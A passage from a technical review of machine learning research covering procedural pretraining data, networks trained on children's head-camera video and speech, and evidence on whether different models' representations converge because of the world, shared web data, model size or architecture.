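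These accuracies can't be compared with the linear-probe results for shaders, because the classifiers got no further training on photographs. As with CLIP models and sketches, a network can fail such a test even if its representation contains the necessary information. Generated images look much better under a self-supervised objective. Choi and colleagues found linear-probe accuracies of 28.2% to 29.2% for images from diffusion models, the usual kind of text-to-image generator, compared with 23.9% for FractalDB, although they didn't include photographs as a training set. *Fake & Square* (2025) cites SynCLR, a self-supervised method, as evidence that learning from generated images can rival learning from real ones. How generated images compare with photographs probably depends on both the objective and the choice of prompts.

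*VisionFoundry* (2026) ran a more closely matched test. It fine-tuned two versions of a model that answers questions about images, one on photographs and the other on pictures generated from captions of those photographs. Both versions used the same questions and answers. The version trained on generated pictures scored 0.3 to 2.6 points higher on five benchmarks. However, the questions came from the captions, so the generated pictures may have matched them better than the photographs did. The model had also learned most of its visual features before fine-tuning.

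### Procedural data before text

Language models learn facts and general skills from the same text. Strings generated by an algorithm contain no facts, so training on them can show whether a model can learn some of those skills without the facts.

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained transformers briefly on the output of simple algorithms, such as sorted lists or balanced brackets, and then on ordinary data. After about two million procedural tokens, or 0.3% of the amount of text, a model reached the usual error on web text with 55% of the text it would otherwise need. It needed 67% of the usual data for computer code and 86% for mathematics problems, with somewhat more procedural data. Models with up to 1.3 billion parameters also benefited.

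The benefit depends on the structure of the strings. In small models, training on balanced brackets raised accuracy from about 10% to 98% on retrieving an item from a long list. Shuffling the procedural sequences, which keeps their symbols but destroys their order, eliminated the gains on such tasks. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer also removed most of the benefit, so the benefit does not come only from the size of the weights.

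For pure code, keeping only the procedurally trained attention layers and resetting the rest worked best. For ordinary text, keeping only the feed-forward layers worked best, and 42% of the text was then enough. The result for text is puzzling because many researchers believe that feed-forward layers store facts, and the strings contain none.

Training a language model on procedural data first can help it more than starting with text. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) generated data from grids of cells, using a small neural network to update each cell based on its neighbours. Starting with 164 million tokens of this data improved later language modelling by up to 6%, and worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of good natural text.

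The effects of training depend heavily on which rule generates the data. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) trained models to track a stack, a memory that always removes its newest item. After "add A, add B, remove, add C", a stack contains A and C. A queue removes its oldest item, so it would contain B and C. Stack training improved a 135-million-parameter model's later answers to questions that need several dependent steps by up to 3.9 points out of 100, although its error on ordinary text hardly changed. Queue training produced a similar error on text but worse answers than no procedural training.

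The order of training also mattered. Stack training helped most when it came before the text training, less when it came in the middle, and not at all when it came afterwards. Two models can therefore receive the same data in the same proportions and still end up with different abilities because they received it in a different order.

*Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (2025) reports that vision transformers learned faster and became more accurate after a short warm-up on strings of symbols from formal grammars, including when they were then trained on ImageNet. The effect was strongest in the later layers, whereas ordinary visual pretraining mostly affects the early ones. The strings contained no images, so the transformers can't have learned features for edges or textures from them. They may have learned a general way of combining information from different positions, but that wouldn't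 easily explain why the benefit appeared in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, as well as in the attention layers.

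## What do models learn from the data a child receives?

Unlike procedural images, a young child's experience comes from the real world, but there is much less of it and it is less varied, since most of it comes from a few rooms and a few people. Researchers train networks on this experience to find out how much a general learning method can learn from it, and whether the small amount of data or its unusual content limits learning more.

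### How much a child sees and hears

A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has had about 8,800 hours of visual experience by age two. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, cite estimates that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 4 to 14 million by age two. Current large language models train on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). One trillion words is about 70,000 times the higher estimate for a two-year-old. Images are harder to compare because a child sees a continuous stream, but looking at each of CLIP's 400 million captioned images for one second would take about 25 years at 12 hours a day.

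Most of the evidence comes from two collections of video that families recorded with cameras on their children's heads. SAYCam has 472 hours from three children, known as S, A and Y, who wore the camera between the ages of 6 and 31 months, usually for an hour or two a week. *The BabyView dataset* (Long, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) describes the other collection, BabyView, which has 868 hours from 31 families. BabyView's camera is sharper and has a taller field of view, which takes in both adults' faces and the objects in a child's hands. Neither collection is a random sample. SAYCam's children were all the first children of academics, and 24 of the 31 BabyView families include a parent with a graduate degree.

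In the data a child receives, the same objects and words recur in the same activities, such as meals, while many others hardly appear. In the part of SAYCam that Vong and colleagues used, "ball" has 481 examples, while "pizza", "crib" and "desk" have three each.

What people say also rarely describes what the child is looking at. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience using multimodal language*, used CLIP to score how well utterances in BabyView matched the video frames recorded at the same time. Only 12.6% of utterances matched closely, with a range of about 8% to 16% across families. Many of the rest were about absent things or addressed to other adults. People could match some pairs that CLIP scored low, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

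### Learning words from one child's recordings

Vong and colleagues tested whether a network could learn what words refer to from such recordings. They took 61 hours of video from child S, about 1% of the child's waking hours between 6 and 25 months, and paired 600,000 frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances containing 225,000 words. The researchers estimate that this is 0.8% to 2.2% of the words S heard in that time, but if S heard 2 to 7 million words a year, it would be 2% to 7%.

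The network was trained with CLIP's objective, with frames as the images and utterances as the captions. In the test, the network received a word and four pictures and had to choose the matching picture, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. One version of the test used 22 words and frames from S's recordings, and the other used 64 words and pictures of single objects on a white background.

| Model | S's own scenes | Objects on white |
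|---|---|---|
| Trained on S's recordings | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Same, with frames and utterances mismatched | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| Same, with an untrained image encoder | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Linear probe trained on labelled pictures | 81.6% | 90.7% |

The network trained on mismatched pairs did little better than chance, so learning depended on pairing words with what the child saw as they were spoken. In familiar scenes, the model trained on matched pairs came within about 5 points of CLIP, although ambiguous categories such as "floor" may have lowered CLIP's score. On isolated objects, it trailed CLIP by 65 points.

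The linear probe used the image encoder trained on S's video. Its 90.7% accuracy on isolated objects suggests that the image representation separates most of them, and that the model's main failure was in connecting them to the right words. But Vong and colleagues didn't report the same probe on an untrained encoder, and objects on a white background may be easy to separate even without training.

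The model's mistakes reflect the child's daily life. S's family said "hand" mostly when S was playing in sand, so the model associated the word with sand.

In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric input*, Vong and Lake (2025) repeated the experiment with all three SAYCam children, using automatic transcripts. On 41 words, the best models for S, Y and A scored about 51%, 49% and 43%. They suspect A's model did worst because A's parents often talked to each other about things that weren't in view.

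More video of the same child helped only a little. Training on all of S's recordings instead of the original 61 hours, with automatic transcripts for both, raised accuracy on the 22-word test from 56.9% to 63.2%. CLIP scored 66.7%, though, which suggests there wasn't much room for improvement. Vong and Lake conclude that the dataset matters more than the architecture, because replacing the simple text encoder with a small transformer made no consistent difference. They used the same kind of image encoder throughout, so they tested only part of the architecture.

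### Mismatched words and pictures

BabyView allows a test with many more families. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained image-text models on four datasets with roughly equal numbers of frames and utterances: BabyView, instructional videos, captioned photographs, and head-camera video of adults from the Ego4D collection. They then tested each model on nouns, adjectives and simple grammar by having it choose between two options, using words from its own training data. They also deliberately mismatched some of the photographs and captions.

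| Training data | CLIP-style model | Caption-generating model |
|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' head cameras | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 66.5% | 61.9% |
| Same, 50% mismatched | 64.6% | 55.3% |
| Same, 75% mismatched | 61.2% | 50.9% |
| Same, 100% mismatched | 48.8% | 49.4% |

Chance is 50%, so the BabyView models learned almost nothing that this test could detect. This is consistent with the results for S, since Vong and colleagues' model also did poorly on pictures that looked unlike its training video.

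The last three rows use the same pictures and the same amount of data, so they isolate the effect of matching. In BabyView, roughly one utterance in eight matches the view. That rate is between those in the last two rows, and the CLIP-style model's accuracy drops by 12 points from one row to the next, so mismatched speech alone could explain most of BabyView's low score. The estimate is rough because a short remark that matches the view usually contains less information than a caption.

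Lin and colleagues conclude that how well the data is matched matters more than the choice of architecture. But when three-quarters of the captions were wrong, the CLIP-style model still scored 61.2%, while the caption-generating model was near chance. The harm from poorly matched data therefore depends a lot on the learning method.

Results also depend on the choice of test. *BabyVLM-V2* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a compact model trained from scratch on infant recordings beat GPT-4o on some of ten tasks adapted from a set of tests for young children.

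### Learning to see without words

In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) trained self-supervised networks on SAYCam's frames alone, without speech. They chose vision transformers because these have little built-in structure. Their version starts without information about which parts of the image are next to each other.

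They compared the networks on nine tests of recognising and outlining objects and scenes, using simple readouts from frozen representations. The scores below are averages, relative to the same transformer trained on all of ImageNet.

| Training data | Relative score |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 18.6% |
| Child S, 194 hours | 69.7% |
| Child A, 141 hours | 66.5% |
| Child Y, 137 hours | 64.5% |
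| All three children | 70.2% |
| Adults' head cameras, 200 hours | 65.6% |
| Short YouTube clips, 200 hours | 74.5% |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 69.7% |

The children's homes and habits differed, but the networks trained on their videos scored within about 5 points of one another. The network trained without labels on S's video placed broad categories such as dogs, birds and vehicles in separate regions. A convolutional network did about as well as the larger transformers, so the result doesn't depend on a particular architecture.

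Some psychologists have argued that infants need innate knowledge of objects and categories because their experience is too limited to learn from. Orhan and Lake's results count against this view of broad categories, which a general-purpose network learned from a few weeks' worth of waking vision. The results are weaker evidence that a network can learn from such data to see objects as separate things. The networks trained on children's video relied more on the background than the one trained on ImageNet, and a related model that completed half-hidden pictures got colours and rough outlines right but did poorly on details such as a dog's legs. The networks also benefited from the child's choices about where to look and what to pick up.

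Two comparisons in the table help separate the effects of the amount and kind of data. Scores for the models trained on about 200 hours of video ranged only from 65.6% to 74.5%, so a child's view was neither much better nor much worse than other video. Cutting ImageNet to a tenth, which changes only the amount, lowered the score by 30 points. The model trained on the remaining 128,000 or so photographs scored about as well as the one trained on S's 3.5 million frames, most of which are nearly identical to the frames before and after them.

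More hours of video didn't close the gap. Long and colleagues trained a newer self-supervised transformer on SAYCam and BabyView and measured its linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet. SAYCam alone gave 52.5%, and adding half or all of BabyView gave 53.3%, compared with 77.6% for training on ImageNet itself. BabyView's sharper video didn't help either. A larger and more varied set of adults' head-camera videos gave only 54.4%, so the difficulty isn't specific to children's videos.

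Long and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that matching ImageNet training would take more than ten million hours of video, or over a thousand years of continuous footage. That extrapolation is too long to be reliable, but the flat curve is still informative. More video from the same homes adds little new to see, just as more images from the same shader programs barely improved the networks trained on them.

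### A different objective

The flat curve might also reflect the training method. Common self-supervised methods, including the one Long and colleagues used, learn from altered views of single images and ignore the abundant motion in head-camera video. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) instead trained a transformer to predict one video frame from another taken a fraction of a second earlier. The network received the whole first frame but only 10% of the second, in scattered patches. It had to use the first frame to determine what things looked like and the patches to work out how they moved.

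The researchers could then use the network without training it further. To outline an object, for example, they shifted one small patch of it and checked which other parts of the picture the network predicted would move with it.

When trained on BabyView, the network correctly identified the farther of two points over 90% of the time, and it outlined objects about as well as some systems trained on human-drawn outlines. It achieved most of the performance of the same network trained on far more varied internet video. On most tasks, training on 132 hours of video from a single child worked about as well as training on 868 hours from 34 children.

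Neither the small amount of data nor its narrow content was much of an obstacle to learning about depth, motion and object boundaries. A few rooms contain many examples of objects moving and blocking one another from view, but few kinds of animals or vehicles. Aw and colleagues didn't test whether their network can recognise named categories, which the other networks had the most trouble with.

Although the training data supplied the content, their result also depended on the researchers' training objective and their carefully designed way of using the network. When they hid 45% of both frames instead, which gives the network the same total amount of information, performance was much worse. When they kept the original training but read the representation by matching similar features, the network was only about as good as standard self-supervised ones.

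The training objective also changed how much the data affected agreement with brains. Training an existing video model on BabyView instead of its usual data lowered its ability to predict responses in higher visual areas by 10.4%, compared with about 2% for the new network.

### Starting with blurred vision

A head camera records the same sharpness and contrast whatever the child's age, but a young infant's vision is blurred, weak in colour and insensitive to faint contrasts. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes networks trained on images that imitate how visual sharpness, colour vision and contrast sensitivity develop, separately and in every combination.

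Shape bias, the tendency to classify by shape when texture disagrees, was 0.34 with ordinary training. It rose to 0.41 when only sharpness developed and to 0.44 when both sharpness and colour did. The effect was much larger when contrast sensitivity developed too. The researchers' explanation is that strong contrasts mostly mark the overall structure of objects while faint ones carry texture, so a network that can't detect faint contrasts at first has to start with shape. Experiments by Lampinen and colleagues suggest that features learned early keep a larger share of the representation.

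Comparing the combinations shows which kind of degradation matters, but not whether the order matters. Hermann and colleagues had nearly tripled a ResNet-50's shape bias with augmentations such as blur and colour distortion, applied in no developmental order, so the degraded images may provide much of the benefit whatever their order.

Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, apply a similar sequence to self-supervised networks. Their videos of objects go from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp, which they argue makes vision more robust. The order of a child's experiences may matter less than the development of the eye. Aw and colleagues trained one version of their network on a single child's video in order of age, in a single pass, and it did about as well as the version trained in random order.

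### Language models with a child's word budget

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that started in 2023, limits the training text for language models to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The larger limit is meant to approximate the number of words a ten-year-old could have received. However, according to *LongTail-Swap* (2025), the standard collections combine speech to children with Wikipedia, children's stories, telephone conversations and film subtitles. BabyLM therefore mainly tests how well models learn from a small amount of text, rather than from the kind of language a child hears.

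*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the first winners were trained on far less text than Meta's Llama 2 but beat it on the challenge's own tests. Those tests focus heavily on grammar, and a model can do well on them without knowing many facts.

The best-known gains came from changing how models learn from the text. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes the 2025 challenge, which allowed ten passes through the text but set no limit on computing power. In the 10-million-word category, the winner on standard language tasks learned by filling in hidden words and adjusted which words were hidden during training. Other strong entries combined this objective with next-word prediction. These results suggest that the objective mattered more than architecture or the choice of text. However, a competition between complete systems isn't a controlled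 comparison, and the limited choice of text gave data selection less chance to make a difference.

### Speech to children compared with other text

More text clearly improves a model's grammar. Long and colleagues trained GPT-2 on two million words each from BabyView, SAYCam and CHILDES, an archive of hand-transcribed conversations with children. On a grammar test where chance is 50%, the models scored 63.5%, 63.3% and 63.7% respectively. The automatic transcripts evidently did no harm, despite an error rate of about one word in three. Training on all 29 million words of English in CHILDES raised the score to 78.3%. Unlike more hours of video, more conversation of the same kind helped considerably.

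All three sources consist of speech around children, so we can't tell from them whether such speech is better than other text. Lin and colleagues made that comparison possible by also training two language models, BERT and GPT-2, on only the words in their four datasets.

| Training text | BERT, grammar | BERT, meaning | GPT-2, grammar | GPT-2, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech in children's homes (BabyView) | 72.9% | 71.8% | 61.7% | 55.8% |
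| Speech from adults' head cameras | 76.8% | 73.7% | 57.4% | 57.3% |
| Speech from instructional videos | 76.4% | 79.5% | 56.5% | 59.7% |
| Photograph captions | 71.1% | 81.4% | 58.4% | 71.8% |

Training on BabyView, which is speech from children's homes, gave GPT-2 its best grammar score but BERT only its third best, so it has no reliable advantage for grammar. Both models scored lowest on meaning when trained on it. Shorter utterances probably explain part of that gap. The datasets had similar numbers of utterances, but the average utterance has 5 words in BabyView, 10 in the captions and 13 in the instructional videos. However, speech from adults' head cameras averages only 4 words per utterance and still scored slightly higher than BabyView on meaning, which length can't explain. The meaning tests include visual properties of objects, which favours captions. BabyView also includes everything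 people said near the child, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speech addressed to children.

*Baby Scale* (2026) reports a similar split in models trained on individual BabyView children's transcripts. The models' grammar improved acceptably as the amount of text grew, but their grasp of meaning and knowledge of the world improved more slowly than in models trained on synthetic text. Results also varied substantially from child to child. Apart from the amount of text, the best predictor of a model's performance was a combination of how words were distributed and how people interacted in the conversations. Broadly the same properties help children learn to talk.

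## Do models converge because of the world or because of shared web data?

When two large models represent things alike, both may have picked up how the world is organised. But most large models learn from the internet, so they may also be alike because they learned from much the same web pages.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues favour the explanation that models converge because of the world. They named their hypothesis after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know real objects only by their shadows. In their hypothesis, images and texts are like the shadows, and models trained on either increasingly recover the reality that produced both.

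"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models with different architectures, objectives and training data. It grouped the models by how many tasks in a varied benchmark each could solve, then computed mutual nearest-neighbour scores on photographs of scenes. The most capable models had more similar representations to one another than the weak ones did.

The second piece of evidence compares vision models with language models. Each vision model gives a set of similarities between Wikipedia images, and each language model gives a set of similarities between the images' captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more often an image and its caption had the same neighbours in the two models. The highest score for this overlap was 0.16, compared with about 0.01 by chance. CLIP models, which learn from captions, matched language models better than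 purely visual models did, but lost some of this advantage when fine-tuned on ImageNet labels.

Huh and colleagues propose three causes:

- Fewer representations are good for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks and data leaves less room for differences.
- If there is a best representation, larger models are more likely to find it.
- Networks tend towards simple solutions, and larger networks may do so more strongly.

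The second cause doesn't fit the Re-Align contest, where the vision models with the most similar representations were small ones.

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for where convergence leads. Take a model that learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. Under idealised conditions, its vectors for observations a and b satisfy

f(a) · f(b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ) + c,

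where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together and c is a constant. If every event in the world has exactly one picture and exactly one description, pictures and descriptions occur together exactly as often as the events do. A vision model and a language model then learn the same table.

In this argument, the events in the training data are a fair sample of the events in the world. Suppose that 10% of moments involve an umbrella, 20% involve rain, and 8% involve both. Umbrellas and rain then occur together four times as often as they would if they were independent, and the natural logarithm of this ratio is 1.39. If photographers tend to stay indoors when it rains, the ratio in their photographs might be only 2, which gives 0.69. Two vision models trained on these photographs would agree on 0.69, although the true value is 1.39. Agreement between models therefore can't show by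 itself whether they have learned the statistics of the world or those of a shared sample.

Some statistics seem to match across very different samples. Huh and colleagues derived one arrangement of colours from how often colours occur together in small photographs, and others from language models. All of these roughly resembled the arrangement that people perceive. The photographs had no captions, so the two methods shared no training examples.

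"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" lists several limits to its argument, but shared training data isn't among them. A picture can't express "I believe in the freedom of speech", and the paper's proof covers only observations that lose no information. The paper reports no similar convergence in robotics, and none is expected in systems built for one narrow task. Researchers may also be steering models towards human-like representations. The paper leaves open whether its alignment score of 0.16, out of a maximum of 1, means strong agreement with some noise or mostly disagreement.

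*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes two readings of the hypothesis: that models converge on a shared statistical model, and the stronger reading that they recover the structure of reality. It argues that the evidence doesn't yet support the stronger reading, since some of the apparent agreement could reflect spurious correlations.

### How far the training collections overlap

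The language models in the comparison with images came from three families: LLaMA, OpenLLaMA and BLOOM. About 82% of the training mixture for Meta's original LLaMA came from Common Crawl, either directly or through C4, a cleaned version of it. OpenLLaMA's developers used an open reproduction of that mixture. About 38% of BLOOM's training text came from OSCAR, which is also made from Common Crawl. All three families also learned from Wikipedia, the source of the test captions.

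The image collections come from the web too. LAION also draws on Common Crawl, and OpenAI gathered CLIP's training pairs from the public internet. To train DINOv2, the self-supervised vision model that Huh and colleagues used most prominently, Meta searched a large web crawl for pictures resembling those in ImageNet and other established datasets.

These facts show that developers use common sources, but not that their models train on identical pages, because each developer filters the material differently. A vision model trained without text has no training examples in common with a language model, so copies of the same pages can't directly explain why the two represent images and their captions similarly.

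If shared web data explains the convergence, the cause must be the distribution of subjects in that data. People photograph and write about many of the same things, such as weddings, pets and football, and leave out many of the same things. Models could agree because they learned this selection, even if they trained on none of the same pages. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* raises the related possibility that the apparent convergence comes from the datasets researchers commonly use.

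### Varying the overlap

Comparing released models can't settle this, because nobody controlled what they learned from. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, first released in 2025, describes a direct test. The researchers trained pairs of small networks and varied the share of training examples that the two had in common, from none to all. They held the architecture, the task and the amount of data constant, and repeated each comparison with ten pairs of image networks or six pairs of language models. These are the CKA scores given by straight lines fitted to the results:

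| Network and training data | Test inputs | No overlap | Full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 photographs | CIFAR-100 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet photographs | TinyImageNet | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 photographs | House numbers | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Small language model, Shakespeare | Shakespeare | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Small language model, Shakespeare | Wikipedia articles | 0.78 | 0.85 |
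| Image autoencoder, CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Training on shared examples made networks more alike in most settings. The fitted lines matched the results in the first two rows almost perfectly, but the results on Wikipedia articles were very scattered. The effect was also modest, since image classifiers with no training photographs in common were still about 80% as similar as those trained on identical photographs.

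The researchers made the two non-overlapping sets by splitting a single dataset, so both halves had the same distribution. Suppose a pattern appears in 10% of a collection's images. In a random sample of 25,000, its share will typically be within about 0.2 percentage points of 10%, and the same is true of a second sample that shares no images with the first. Networks learn from such regularities, so they learn nearly the same thing from either sample. The experiment therefore measures the effect of sharing particular examples while the distribution stays the same, and it doesn't show that data explains only a fifth of the similarity. The networks also had the same architecture and task, which presumably accounts for some of the remaining similarity.

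Another experiment comes closer to changing the distribution. The researchers trained small language models on up to three collections each, chosen from children's stories, computer code, Shakespeare, web text, textbooks and Wikipedia articles, and varied how many collections two models shared. On text from collections that neither model had used, the fitted CKA rose from 0.58 when the models shared none to 1.00 when they shared all. This increase of 0.42 is six times the 0.07 found when the researchers divided Shakespeare's works. The ratio is rough because the points were again scattered and the test texts differed, but sharing a source evidently mattered more than sharing particular passages.

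The task had a large effect too. Both networks were trained on exactly the same synthetic images, each combining a shape, a digit and a colour. When one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit, CKA was about 0.01. When both learned to name all three, it was about 0.65. This is an extreme case, because the shape in these images gives no information about the digit, whereas tasks involving real photographs usually have something in common. Still, it shows that networks trained on identical data can learn very different representations.

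The version published in 2026 reports clear evidence for classification in vision and language, and weaker trends for models that generate text. It also reports that images altered to fool one vision model are more likely to fool another if the two have similar representations.

### Correcting for the size of the models

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that similarity scores can rise merely because models get bigger, so some of the reported convergence is due to neither the world nor shared web data.

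The first is width, the number of units in a layer. Two unrelated tables of random numbers, each with n rows for the inputs and d columns for the units, have a CKA of roughly d / (n + d) rather than zero. With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 for 1,024 units and 0.8 for 4,096. Real representations vary mostly along a few directions, so the effect on them is usually smaller, but it still grows with width. The chance level of the mutual nearest-neighbour score doesn't depend on the number of units.

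Depth can also inflate similarity scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers give 2,304, so the highest score tends to rise with depth even if the models have nothing in common.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling. Their procedure is:

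1. Compute the score for the correctly matched inputs, such as images and their own captions.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each image is paired with a random caption, and compute the score again.
3. Repeat this 200 times, say, and find the threshold τ that marks the top 5% of all the scores.
4. Compute the corrected score, max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 ), where s is the original score and 1 is the highest possible value.

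For example, a narrow pair of models might score 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, and a wide pair 0.80 with a threshold of 0.75. The corrected score is 0.2 for both, so the wide pair's apparent advantage disappears. To correct for depth, the researchers apply the same shuffle to every layer and record the highest score each time. They then compare the real maximum with the maxima that chance produced across the same layers.

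They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions as Huh and colleagues had done. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models:

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (the mismatch left after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
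| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

After correction for model size, the trend towards agreement in overall geometry mostly disappeared, but the trend in neighbours remained. A version of CKA that gives weight only to very close items showed no agreement after correction. This suggests that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues propose calling this narrower claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student. Video models and language models showed the same pattern.

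The correction makes the evidence for some kind of convergence much stronger, but it doesn't show what caused it. Shuffling destroys every relation between the two models' representations, whatever produced it, so two models that agree because they learned from the same web pages would pass the test as easily as two that had independently learned the same facts about the world.

### Similarity without training

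Models might also be alike because of their architecture. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 800 reasoning problems. The trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, compared with 0.864 for untrained copies with random weights. The untrained copies also shared more nearest neighbours, 59.2% compared with 43.5%. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from the transformer architecture, and that training makes models less alike.

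If so, the raw similarity of trained models is poor evidence of a shared picture of reality. But in the same paper's main analyses, trained models had average CKAs of 0.897 on hard problems and 0.830 on easy ones, about the same as the untrained models. The figure of 0.612 must depend on the choice of layers or settings, so it's hard to say whether training lowers similarity, or by how much.

The untrained score is still surprisingly high. Width could explain some of the CKA, since the models have thousands of units per layer and there were only 800 problems, but it can't explain the shared neighbours. The problems came from four benchmarks with different formats. Networks with random weights may preserve obvious differences between the texts, such as their length and repeated words, and so agree on which problems are alike.

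Usama and Chang also found that models were more alike on the problems most of them got wrong, and see this as evidence against convergence on reality. The pattern was reversed for mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. A model can also represent a question accurately and still fail to answer it, which weakens the argument.

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, found that training had the opposite effect in vision. They compared convolutional networks started from different random weights, measuring the correlation between two networks' vectors after rotating one set to best match the other. Training on ImageNet raised this score by an average of 145% in the first half of the layers and 494% in the second half. Usama and Chang used a different measure and studied text rather than images, either of which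 may explain part of the disagreement. At least in vision, shared architecture alone doesn't explain why trained networks are alike.

### How early the similarity appears

Kapoor and colleagues also tracked the similarity during training. Most of it appeared within the first epoch (one pass through the training images), long before accuracy stopped rising. Vision transformers and self-supervised networks showed much the same pattern. In small language models from the Pythia family, similarity peaked after 8 to 10 billion tokens, then levelled off or fell slightly, although the models kept getting better at predicting text up to 300 billion tokens.

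This counts against the first of the three causes that Huh and colleagues proposed. If models became alike because few representations can solve hard tasks, their similarity should keep growing as the models get better at those tasks. Kapoor and colleagues instead attribute the similarity to shared input statistics and architecture. Their explanation fits the solvable linear networks described earlier, which learn the strongest correlations in their data first.

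The timing of convergence doesn't show whether the world or shared web data causes it, because one epoch of ImageNet already includes more than a million photographs and the networks in each comparison had all learned from the same dataset. Kapoor and colleagues also note that their measures may miss subtler changes later in training. The result is consistent with the finding that more capable models are more alike, because that finding comes from comparing different finished models, including much larger ones.

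Kapoor and colleagues also tested the ImageNet networks on 17 sets of unusual pictures, including altered photographs and sketches. The networks' early layers agreed about as well as they did on ordinary photographs, but their later layers agreed less, and the drop was larger for sets on which the networks were less accurate. If the networks had learned a general model of the visible world, we would expect them to agree more on a sketch of a dog. Agreement in the later layers seems partly limited to the kind of images the networks were trained on.

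### Comparing models with brains

Vision networks can be compared with human brains, which didn't learn mainly from the web. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner split the representations of many vision networks into more than 200,000 dimensions. For each dimension, they measured how well other networks could predict it by regression, and how well brain scans of eight people could predict it. The networks were given the same 872 photographs that the people viewed.

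Chen and Bonner found that most dimensions were specific to one network. The few that nearly all the networks shared were also the ones that brain activity predicted best. The rank correlation between how widely a dimension was shared and how well brain activity predicted it was 0.65 for networks with different architectures and 0.68 for networks with different tasks. Part of this arises because shared dimensions tend to account for more of the variation within a network. Controlling for that lowered the correlations to 0.40 and 0.32. When Chen and Bonner kept only the five or ten most widely shared dimensions of each network, its overall similarity to the brain even rose slightly.

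They also answer part of the objection about untrained networks. The dimensions shared by untrained networks were much less brain-like and mostly reflected simple properties, such as gradual changes in brightness. Those shared by trained networks grouped pictures by meaning, such as food, animals and sports. Some of the similarity between trained networks is therefore learned.

The same dimensions appear in people, which is good evidence that web images alone aren't responsible for what the networks share. But web photographs also depend on human vision. People choose what to photograph and take pictures from human viewpoints, so a network trained on those pictures learns from a world already filtered by human interests. The brain comparison is therefore better evidence that networks and people share a visual environment than that any observer would reach the same representation.

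The same limit applies to *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, which found rotations that align different people's brain scans. That result doesn't depend on shared web data, but the people had the same kind of brain and a similar everyday environment.

Chen and Bonner acknowledge that their networks were trained on shared image data. In a preliminary check, they compared public networks that had the same architecture and objective but had learned from separate collections of images, showing objects, complex scenes, faces or places. The networks still had some strongly shared dimensions, which were again the most brain-like. This suggests that the shared dimensions don't depend on any one collection, although all the collections consisted of natural photographs.

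### A proof, and what it assumes about data

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, October 2026) proves a version of the hypothesis. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns from positive pairs, inputs that belong together, such as two captions of one photograph. Training brings the vectors of each pair close together. A second part of the objective keeps the vectors spread out, since otherwise the model could give every input the same vector.

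The proof describes the world as a finite list of states, where state z has probability p(z). An image model receives each state as a picture and a language model receives it as a text, with no two states looking or reading the same. Let π(z, z′) be the probability that states z and z′ form a positive pair. For one common kind of JEPA, the best possible vectors come from the leading eigenvectors of the table

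K(z, z′) = π(z, z′) / √( p(z) p(z′) ).

This table contains no pixels or words, so if the image model and the language model have the same p and the same π, they are solving the same problem, and their solutions can differ only by a rotation. The proof also requires a gap between the last eigenvalue the model uses and the next one, because otherwise several solutions would be equally good. The proof applies to the best possible solution, which real training on limited data only approximates.

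Balestriero and LeCun also bound the error when the pairs differ. If K₁ and K₂ are the two tables and δ is the gap in the second one's eigenvalues, the typical distance between matching vectors, after the best rotation, is at most

(2√2 / δ) × ‖K₁ − K₂‖,

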